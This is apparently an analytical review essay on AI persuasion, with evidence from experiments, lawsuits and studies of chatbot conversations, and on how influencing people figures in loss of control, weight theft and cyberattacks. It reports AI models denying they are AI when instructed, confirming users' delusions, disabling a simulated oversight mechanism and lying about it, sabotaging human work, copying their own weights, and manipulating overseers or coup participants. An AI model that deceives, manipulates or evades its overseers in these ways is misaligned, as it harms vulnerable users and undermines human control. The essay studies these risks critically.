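The researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models the direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about whether to admit to being an AI. The text models admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Models from the same company could differ greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it 13% of the time, while its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. The wording of the question explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of model did.

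The researchers counted only clear admissions towards the 8%, so the model did not necessarily lie in the other 92% of cases. An evasive reply scored the same as a false claim to be human. Both fail a user who needs to know, but only the false claim could be deception in Gausen's sense.

The researchers also varied the instructions for the three text models and three speech models that had done best. With no role, these models admitted to being an AI in 75% to 91% of cases. With a role, they admitted it in 52% to 78% of cases, and when the researchers added the line "Never say you are AI", in 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly 90% without a role to below 5% with that line added.

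Instructions can also make models more open about being AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), some models given a professional role described medical school and surgical training they had never had. A model playing a neurosurgeon admitted to being an AI far more often when it was instructed to describe itself truthfully than when it was instructed to be honest in general.

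So a person who controls the model's instructions, such as a fraudster or someone trying to get into a company's systems, can easily hide that it is a machine, and asking "Are you a bot?" offers little protection. There is much less evidence that models hide what they are on their own initiative. The best models usually admitted to being AI when they had no role to play, and the models that claimed false medical careers were playing one. But even if a model always told the truth when asked, many people wouldn't learn that it was an AI, because most of the participants didn't ask directly.

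## Is AI influence already doing harm outside the laboratory?

Gausen cited reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories to argue that the problem is urgent. All of these existed long before chatbots, so a report that someone talked to a chatbot and then came to harm doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm. Outside a controlled trial, there is rarely a control group to test whether it did.

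### Deaths and lawsuits

Some of the most detailed public accounts of deaths come from court cases. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his loved ones and coached him towards suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). By February 2026, a California court was coordinating twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on one day in October.

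Some of the lawsuits concern deaths other than suicide. Fortune (2025) reported on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In another suit, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the medicine contributed to her death.

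These are allegations by one side, but the families often have records of the conversations, which can show more than the fact that someone used a chatbot. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, left a painting with a message about how "the flourishing mind suffers". In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that "flourishing" and the Greek word for it came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The idea is unusual, so its appearance in both places suggests that the conversations affected how he thought. It doesn't show whether he or ChatGPT brought the idea up, or how much the idea had to do with his death.

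The number of cases can't show whether chatbots cause harm either, because so many people use them. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If 9 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate, that would be 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have talked to it about their despair. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and that effect would be far too small to detect in a trial with a few thousand people, like Kirk's. Lawsuits also come only from people who believe a chatbot did harm, so they don't show how often chatbots help, for example by persuading someone to ring a friend.

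Court rulings may not settle whether AI influence caused harm. In April 2026, a federal judge let a second suit over the Adams killing go ahead, but The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a dispute about whether the family could sue in two courts at once. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state might prove that without proving what caused any particular death. OpenAI could also win a case in which ChatGPT did influence someone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn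 anyone.

AISI states without qualification that widely available chatbots "have influenced young people toward self-harm and dangerous behaviours". This is quite likely true of some young people, given what the families describe, but the lawsuits alone don't establish that the chatbots were a cause.

### Delusions and conspiracy theories

Some researchers have linked long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Østergaard and colleagues on such cases and the harm that followed. A doctor who sees such a patient has to work out whether the chatbot fed the delusion, whether the patient was already falling ill and began talking to it for hours because it kept responding, or both.

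Sharma's team, two of whom worked at Anthropic, searched for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they defined as a person having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models grade the conversations. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's real values, the models mostly graded the potential for disempowerment, then checked for signs that it had happened, such as regret.

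| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

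The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so it isn't a fraction of the column before it.

A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these every day. Some may come from people who return each day with the same delusion, so the number of new people could be lower. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, which would be roughly 300,000 a day at the same scale. This shows how often people in serious trouble talk to Claude, but not whether Claude contributed to the trouble.

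In the worst conversations, Claude told people that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches or chance meetings as proof that relatives or intelligence services were after them. Usually the user proposed the story and asked whether they were crazy, Claude endorsed the story, and the user built on the answer. About 720 conversations in the sample (0.048%) showed signs of a distorted belief. Some of these people had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, and most still held the belief. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them were more likely to regret it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

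This is good evidence that chatbots take part in such episodes and sometimes make the mistake a friend would most want to avoid, but weaker evidence that chatbots cause the episodes. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how many of these users would have reached the same conclusions with a search engine, in an online forum or on their own. But they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they saw only single conversations and people who act on bad advice don't always return to report it.

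The grading adds some uncertainty. The model's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" case that the model called "severe" would count as a success. When severe cases are this rare, a few such mistakes could change the rate considerably.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. A developer who relies on such ratings will therefore miss the problem, and may make it worse by training on them. But when the team selected answers with one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, the share of disempowering replies didn't change much.

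The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. As the models improved, fewer people may have rated ordinary failures, so troubling conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

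AI can also weaken conspiracy beliefs. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. The AI in that experiment was meant to argue against the theory, whereas the Claude users mostly wanted agreement and got it. Counting only the people whom chatbots lead into conspiracy theories would therefore overstate the harm to the public as a whole, though the benefit to others doesn't reduce the harm to those people.

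### Fraud

In fraud cases, it's usually clear that somebody influenced the victim. Suppose Helen, a bookkeeper, pays a false invoice because a caller with her manager's voice tells her to. She wouldn't have paid without the call, so the call caused the loss. Whether the AI that imitated the voice also caused it depends on what the fraudster would have done without AI. If he would have sent a forged email and Helen would have fallen for that too, the AI changed how he deceived her but didn't cause the loss.

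Totals for "AI-assisted fraud" are hard to interpret, even when they come from the police, because they include losses that would have happened without AI and miss victims who never learn that the voice or message came from a machine. A better measure would compare how often fraudsters succeed, and how many people they can approach, with and without AI. The number of people they can approach may matter more, because a fraudster who can hold a thousand conversations at once will find more victims even if each conversation is no more convincing than before.

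The laboratory results on charity donations and AI-generated voices make a real effect plausible, but the donors gave only pennies, and the charity was genuine.

### Elections and propaganda

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in politics after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found very few. We might expect to see more if AI can persuade better than champion debaters, since many people in politics would pay for that ability. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that these weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that late persuasion by AI should have helped them beat their poll numbers. Instead, polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

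The argument from the polls is suggestive at best. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The experiments also found that AI is most persuasive in conversation. AI-generated advertisements don't converse with voters, and very little of the campaigning involved conversation.

The campaigns that tried conversation provide better evidence. In one, chatbots texted voters, and 1.7% of the voters replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted. Even if the chatbot moved each of those 340 by ten points on a 100-point scale, as in the laboratory, the average shift across everyone targeted would be about 0.03 points.

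Foreign propaganda has done no better, according to Tadepalli. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, meaning none had gained traction with real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is fairly convincing evidence that they failed, since posts can't influence people who don't see them. But it covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and OpenAI has an interest in finding that misuse of its product achieves little. We know that these operations, like the advertisements, involved AI, but we have almost no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

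### The difficulty of getting a hearing

The participants in the experiments had agreed to pay attention. Simon argues that in ordinary life, getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. That saving of a quarter to a half is useful but not revolutionary, because AI can write messages for almost nothing but getting voters to read them is still expensive.

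Tadepalli adds that volunteers may hold their opinions less firmly than other people and trust the AI by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has neither advantage. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gave more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the laboratory evidence. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI was more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional such as a salesperson. This estimate used a broad sense of persuasion that includes building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe.

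AI may have political effects that are too small to detect. A half-point shift could decide a close election, but nobody could identify it in the result when polls are off by four points. Use may also lag behind ability, since campaigns have spent decades learning to make advertisements and only a year or two learning to use chatbots. Both are reasonable explanations for the lack of visible effects, but they are equally consistent with AI having no political effect, so they are reasons to keep looking and not evidence of harm.

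An experiment on Reddit is harder for sceptics to dismiss. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, these accounts used GPT-4o, now an old model, and were more persuasive than about 98% of real users. They succeeded partly by lying, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. The people they argued with weren't paid volunteers and didn't know about the experiment. They had asked for counterarguments, though, so the AI was again addressing people who were already willing to listen.

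The most important reply is that political persuasion may be the wrong place to look for harm. Someone who has talked to a companion app every night for six months has already given it their attention, and often their trust. The persecution stories in Sharma's study typically developed over 30 to 50 messages or more, in conversations that the users had started, so the difficulty of getting attention didn't protect them. The quiet midterms are therefore good evidence about whether a stranger's chatbot can swing an election, but they reveal very little about whether a familiar one can deepen a delusion. The difficulty of getting attention also doesn't protect an employee who works with an AI assistant all day, because the employer has already arranged for them to read what it writes.

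### Three meanings of "urgent"

Gausen's claim could mean that AI influence is doing serious harm now, that the ability to influence people is growing quickly, or that researchers know too little about something already in wide use. The evidence for these three readings differs a lot.

The case that AI influence is already doing harm is reasonable for a small share of users and weak for the public at large. Among people whose delusions a chatbot repeatedly confirmed, at least some probably got worse because of it. The allegations that chatbots contributed to suicides are serious enough that developers shouldn't wait for proof before changing how chatbots respond to people in crisis, particularly when the change is easy to make. But nobody has a credible estimate of how many deaths or delusions AI has caused, and it is a mistake to treat the number of lawsuits or flagged conversations as one.

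AI's ability to persuade people in conversation seems to be growing. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) mentions an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found no significant difference between AI and people. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had shown AI outperforming experts. But some of that change comes from better experiments, and arguing better doesn't by itself get people to listen. Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. If so, the weak effects in the 2026 elections would be a poor guide to later elections. This forecast may be wrong, but it seems a sound reason to prepare.

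The best-supported reason for urgency is how little is known. Gausen herself called the understanding of causal links immature. Studies also lag behind the models, since a month-long trial with a follow-up can take most of a year from plan to publication, and by then many users have moved to a newer model. Linch complains that it is hard to know how persuasive AI was even three months ago.

Developers could close part of this gap faster than anyone else. They could randomly give some consenting users a version of a chatbot that agrees with them less readily, follow both groups across many conversations, and compare how they are doing after six months. With enough users, such a trial could detect effects far too rare for Kirk's or AISI's other experiments to detect. It would show how much harm a developer could prevent by changing the chatbot, which is probably more useful to know than the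 total effect of using one.

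## Which steps in loss of control and weight theft depend on a person?

Gausen's other claim, that influence is foundational, doesn't depend on how much harm chatbots have already done. It depends on how the gravest harms would come about. She didn't spell the argument out, but it probably runs like this:

1. Loss of control, the theft of model weights and a serious cyberattack each take several steps.
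2. At some of these steps, a person has to permit, judge or decide something.
3. An AI system, or someone using one, can change what that person does, believes or feels.
4. So the ability to influence people can help to bring about all of these harms.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the experiments on petitions and donations support the third, at least for actions that take little effort or money. The second needs more care, because influence matters only at steps where the person would otherwise have refused, objected or noticed something. Suppose a manager approves a risky system because a competitor already has one. The step depended on the manager, but the AI had no influence on it if the manager would have approved the system anyway.

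### An old worry

Some people used to think that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it in a "box", connected to the world only by a text screen. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested this with a game. He played the AI, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could let it out and had agreed to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky reported that three of five gatekeepers let him out. The game drew attention to the risk that an AI could persuade the person guarding it, but it is weak evidence about real guards, because he kept the conversations secret and the volunteers weren't guarding anything dangerous.

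In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that could make a superintelligent AI powerful, partly because it might talk its way past such gatekeepers. In 2021 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that persuasive AI could damage a society's ability to think clearly even if no AI system was trying to seize power.

*Hacking humans*, an older forum post, distinguishes three things that an AI might do to a person. It might get them to perform one particular action, change what they value, or overwhelm their independence so thoroughly that they become its agent. Yudkowsky's game needed only a single action. The threats that researchers discuss today differ in what they need:

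| Threat | Where a person decides | What matters most | Who would do the influencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Rating answers in training, interpreting warnings, deploying, restricting or shutting down the system | A false belief that the system is safe | Mostly the model itself |
| Theft of weights | Giving someone access, approving a transfer, following up an alert | An action | Mostly a human attacker, possibly the model |
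| Cyberattack | Granting access, accepting code | An action | Mostly a human attacker, sometimes an AI agent |

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require systems with the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Three of the seven capabilities it lists are directly about other minds: persuasion, deception, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what people believe and want. The other four include a system's ability to act on long-term plans and to copy itself.

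People start making relevant decisions during training. In a common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people preferred. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which this feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no more accurate. Nobody had asked for persuasion, and the systems may not have aimed to mislead anyone, but the people judging the answers still formed false beliefs, which then shaped the systems.

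AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, treats this as a problem of systematic error. People are biased and have limited attention, and the model may know more about the task than they do. For example, someone reading a program may not be able to tell whether it will run.

Averaging more people's ratings reduces random errors but not errors they all share. Suppose each person's rating is typically off by 10 points in a random direction. The average of 100 independent ratings will be off by about 1 point, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if a confident tone adds 5 points to everybody's rating, the average will still be 5 points too high. One AISI proposal is to have a second model point out flaws in the first model's argument. In earlier experiments with human debaters, however, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language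 or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

Once a model is in use, someone has to notice warnings and take them seriously. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told a model to pursue a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when they asked about it. The researchers had set up the scenario and weren't fooled, so the model tried to deceive them but didn't influence them.

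Another experiment did measure the effect on people. The 108 participants had half an hour to work on realistic scenarios with 40,000-word documents. An AI system that sabotaged their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. An engineer with a long log and a helpful summary of it is in a similar position, though probably with more expertise and time.

People can miss an error without being deceived. In a study of 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggestions, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The link with attitude is only an association, but it suggests how a feeling could weaken oversight without anyone deciding to be lenient.

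Someone also decides what a system may do. An agent with access to cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may grant such access, or cut back on safeguards, because of competition. The manager's case is relevant here because people control the permissions, but economic pressure may lead them to grant access without any influence from the AI.

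Restricting an AI system may fall to governments, whose officials also use AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, imagines a politician whose AI assistant falsely reports that a longtime adviser is undermining her. She has reason to trust the assistant. It has given her good advice for months, and when she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Her chief of staff, a think tank and her constituents all seem to confirm the story, but their information comes from the same AI, so their agreement adds little evidence.

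The post assumes close to the worst case, an AI that tries hard to spread a particular falsehood, so the scenario isn't evidence that this will happen. It does explain why officials couldn't simply be more suspicious. Those who check everything will work more slowly than rivals who trust their assistants, which will usually be right. The post suggests giving AI systems with conflicting goals the chance to expose each other's lies, but concedes that officials might dismiss a disagreement between the systems as an ordinary mistake.

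A changed belief matters most in this chain because it can affect every later decision. People who wrongly think a model is safe may rate it well, dismiss a warning about it and give it more access. The belief would have to last for months, and most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades, but a system that people use every day can renew the belief.

The influencer is usually the model, but it could be a person. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be better.

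### Weight theft

To steal and use a model's weights, someone has to get access to them, copy them out of the developer's systems and find computers to run them on. A 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, identified 38 kinds of attack on weights. Some work through employees, such as bribing or blackmailing them, tricking them into revealing a password, or getting an accomplice hired by the developer. Others exploit flaws in software or hardware and don't need an employee's cooperation.

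When an employee is involved, what they do usually matters much more than what they believe. An employee who takes a bribe may understand exactly what is going on. If an AI system offered the bribe, this would count as human influence under Gausen's definition, but Linch, for instance, excludes unskilled financial inducement from persuasion. A company that tested its staff only against clever arguments would not learn whether they would take a bribe.

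In most cases, the influencer would be a criminal or a foreign state using AI as a tool. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend, that a leading AI company uses internally. Such a model might itself manipulate employees to undermine their oversight. Employees who could be talked out of checking a transfer would then be a risk even if no outsider contacted them.

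Dassanayake and colleagues say that people are often the weakest link in cybersecurity, yet such attacks have had little attention. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) offers a possible reason. Personnel security has decades of experience with employees who misuse their access, but its practitioners mostly aren't thinking about AI systems as insiders, and AI experts mostly aren't thinking about insider risk. An AI assistant inside a company complicates the work of both groups, since it may have its own access and influence over colleagues who have more.

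A model might also copy its own weights. In at least one laboratory study, according to Bengio and colleagues, a model copied what researchers had presented as its weights to a new server without having to persuade anyone. The copy would still need a computer to run on. The models in the tests they cite couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, so a willing human would have been useful at that point, though more capable models may need less help.

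Bengio and colleagues suggest that people strongly attached to AI systems might try to remove their restrictions for ethical reasons. An engineer who believed that a model was suffering might go further and copy it to save it. To the company, this would look like an ordinary theft by an insider. But if the engineer would never have done it without months of conversation with the model, the model influenced the theft, whether or not it aimed to.

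### Cyberattack

An attack on another organisation's computers often depends on someone granting access or accepting code. Again, the person's action matters most. A false belief may lead them to act, but it only has to last until they do. The finding that persuasion fades is therefore much less reassuring here than it is for loss of control.

Most such attackers are presumably still people, but they don't have to be. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* points out that in the incident AISI reported, nobody had told the agent to invent the fake identities it used to press a maintainer to approve its code. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a summer 2026 attack on the technology company Hugging Face in which AI stole data without human guidance. An attack without a human attacker may still need a human victim to make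 a mistake, or it may need only a flaw in the software.

### One ability or several?

All three chains include a step that depends on influencing a person, so influence is foundational in a modest sense. But these steps may require different skills. Hiding a fault from an expert, getting a busy employee to approve a request and becoming someone's confidant are quite different tasks, and the petition trials gave reason to doubt that a model's score on one kind of influence predicts its score on another.

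AISI lists human influence and autonomous systems as separate areas of risk. That is a sensible way to organise a research institute, but one team can't use another's test of political persuasion to find out whether a model could mislead the engineers who supervise it. That would take an experiment in which engineers supervise a model.

### Is persuasion the key to an early takeover?

Some researchers make a stronger claim than Gausen's. The basic idea, which Tadepalli describes, is that an AI could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world on its own. In a December 2026 essay, Linch argues that many of the most likely ways for AI to seize power early on would rely heavily on superhuman manipulation. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important concerns, while many others in AI safety treat it as one of many.

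Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being substantially better than the best people at several kinds of influence, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The term doesn't mean hypnosis or arguments that nobody can resist. It also includes changing what people expect of each other. Linch mentions generals who come to think that all the other generals support a coup. If each would join only if the rest did, an AI that told each one that the others had already agreed would be lying to the first few. But the claim could become true as generals believed it and joined, without any of them changing his mind about whether the coup was a good idea.

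An AI might not need to lie to influence people. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) compares a persuader to a market maker, a trader who profits by standing ready to buy and sell shares. Both sides gain from each trade, so neither has to be tricked into it. Similarly, an AI could look for actions that benefit both itself and a person, then truthfully explain how the person would benefit. Binder thinks this strategy sets a minimum for how persuasive an AI could be, and that the minimum for a sufficiently intelligent AI is probably already superhuman. If so, a safeguard that checks only for lies and emotional pressure would miss much dangerous influence.

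A difficulty with Linch's claim is its wide definition of persuasion, which covers deception, selective evidence, relationships, mass movements and the biases that training leaves in a model. Almost any takeover that involves living people would include something on that list. The claim is more informative if it means that an AI with ordinary social skills would fail where a superhuman persuader would succeed, but that version is much harder to show.

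Linch wrote most of the essay before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a November 2026 report on how much AI is accelerating AI research. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, and leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the greater priority.

This weakens the case for persuasion as the *earliest* danger. If AI systems do all the research themselves, they no longer need to persuade the researchers at each stage. But someone still has to pay for the computers and decide whether to let the work continue, and a system that can do AI research might also make its successors better at persuading those people. Linch still thinks much of the essay is roughly right. Like Barnes, Linch also worries that persuasive AI could leave people with false beliefs just when they need to make good decisions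 about AI. This is the essay's other main concern, and it doesn't depend on a takeover.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people can do rather than what an AI can do. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. A goal that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, doesn't count.

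Achieving a goal takes a loop of three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Suppose a hospital wants to stop using any diagnostic AI that misses too many tumours. It senses the problem through error reports, decides at a meeting, and intervenes by switching the program off. If an AI that summarises the reports leaves out the worst cases, sensing fails. If the doctors have got used to deferring to the program, the decision fails. If nobody remembers how to run the department without the program, the intervention fails even though everyone agrees to it.

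Chin and colleagues add three other requirements. People must be able to set and change goals, they must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of an organisation must pursue sufficiently compatible goals. People can lose control when any of these fails, even if no AI gains control of anything. For example, a journal's editors can lose control of what they publish if they receive more AI-generated papers than they can read. This can happen even if they don't believe any false claims in the papers.

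On this account, influence is important to loss of control but not essential. Influence can corrupt what people sense and decide, but control can also fail because of overload, badly chosen permissions or breakdown. The account also makes loss of control very common. A delivery company that loses a truck has lost some control, even if it can send another and still deliver the parcels. Chin and colleagues accept this, and insist on asking who has lost control and at what level. Bengio and colleagues' narrower term is better for catastrophes, but the wider one helps explain how a series of recoverable losses could lead to an unrecoverable one.

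### Systems that are hard to withdraw

One such series begins with people finding an AI system useful. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation may spend so much on a system that it is reluctant to replace it when its goals change. The organisation's staff may also lose the skills they would need to manage without the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began working with it.

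People can often still take back work they have handed to AI systems. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. A company can do that while there are still experienced people to hire, but a whole industry that had worked this way for ten years would find it harder.

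*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes a more extreme version from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. As people hand more work to AI agents, a rogue group of agents could gain control of an AI company and the development of later systems. If governments and militaries depended fully on those systems by then, the agents could seize power by force. Steckler thinks AI is unlikely to overthrow governments and would rather focus on nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military settings. But dependence could make a faulty system hard to remove even if no AI tried to seize power.

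Attachment increases the number of people who don't want the system shut down. In the month-long trial, attachment grew but people's wellbeing did not improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. With 700 million users, that is roughly a million people who might campaign to keep ChatGPT running.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o is a small test of whether this matters. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model in February.

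So users' objections helped to keep a model in service for about six months longer. We can't attribute all of that to attachment, because people also complain when a company removes a tool that suits their work or changes a program they like. We would need to compare these objections with those over an equally useful model that nobody had grown fond of. There is also no good reason to think that GPT-4o planned any of this, and no plan was needed, since people defended it of their own accord.

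The campaign was not an obstacle to regaining control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI could have switched the model off at any time. Keeping it for paying customers was a commercial choice, and a company that had found a serious danger would have had a much stronger reason to refuse users' demands. But the Raines' lawsuit over their son's death concerned this same model, and the allegations didn't stop other users from wanting it back. If many people have had good experiences with a system, a warning that it might harm someone else may not persuade them to give it up.

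## Is the person really the weak link?

An attacker relies on every link in a threat chain, as a ship relies on every link in its anchor chain, so a step that often fails protects everyone else. People can be the weak link, meaning the easiest defence to overcome, without being the critical juncture where an attack would stop. They can also be the critical juncture without being the weak link.

Suppose a receptionist at an AI company lends a pass to anyone with a plausible story. A stricter receptionist would do little to protect the model's weights if a software flaw lets attackers copy them from abroad. At another company, the system can't copy the weights unless Priya approves it with her key. In drills she has refused 999 of 1,000 false requests, yet stopping an attack still depends on her refusal.

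We would need to know how often people give in, and how often the other defences fail, to show that people are the easiest defence to get past. Showing that they are the best place to stop an attack would require knowing what the attacker could still do after a person refused.

### Two routes to the same theft

Nobody has measured the real probabilities, so take some invented ones. An attacker can steal the weights through a software flaw, which works 2% of the time, or through an employee. The route through the employee has three steps. An AI system has to reach someone with the right access (probability 0.5), persuade that person to act (0.1), and get from that action to the weights (0.4). All three must succeed, so we multiply:

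0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.04

Here is how the total changes with the quality of the software and the persuasiveness of the AI:

| Software route | Chance of persuading the employee | Route through the employee | Either route | Either route, if the employee always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
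| 2% | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 2% | 31% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 37% | 30% |

With good software, a more persuasive AI triples the total risk, and an employee who always refused would remove most of that risk. With bad software, the AI can persuade the employee just as easily, but an employee who always refused would only lower the risk from 37% to 30%.

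Because the probabilities of the three steps are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the risk from that route, whether the step was easy or hard for the attacker. The best step to work on is therefore the one whose probability defenders can cut by the largest fraction for the same money. If a second key reduced the probability of the last step from 0.4 to 0.04, it would lower the risk as much as making employees ten times less likely to be persuaded, and it would probably be much easier to do.

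Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. The 0.1 therefore has to be the chance of persuading the people the AI reaches. People who answer messages from strangers may be easier to persuade than their colleagues, so a figure for the average employee could be too low.

Combining the two routes this way assumes that their chances of success are independent. That assumption can also be wrong, since a company with too few security staff may have both bad software and badly prepared employees. The total chance of success is 2% if the two 2% routes always succeed together, and 4% if they never do. The error is therefore modest here, unless a failed attempt on one route helps with the other, for instance by revealing whom to contact.

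### One employee in a hundred

An attacker rarely needs a particular person, and an AI system can write to a great many. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That is alarming, but it assumes that 99 people can refuse without telling anyone. Suppose instead that each person who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting the request, and that a report ends the attempt. Each approach then has a 1% chance of success and a 19.8% chance of ending in a report. Otherwise the attacker moves on. The chance that the attacker succeeds before someone reports the attempt is about:

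0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 5%

On average, the attempt ends after about five people. If half of those who refuse report it, the figure falls to 2%, even though people are no harder to persuade.

The reports help this much only if the attacker approaches people one at a time and the company reacts before the next approach. If the attacker sends all 100 messages at once, the chance that somebody gives in is 63% again, though a quick report might still limit the damage.

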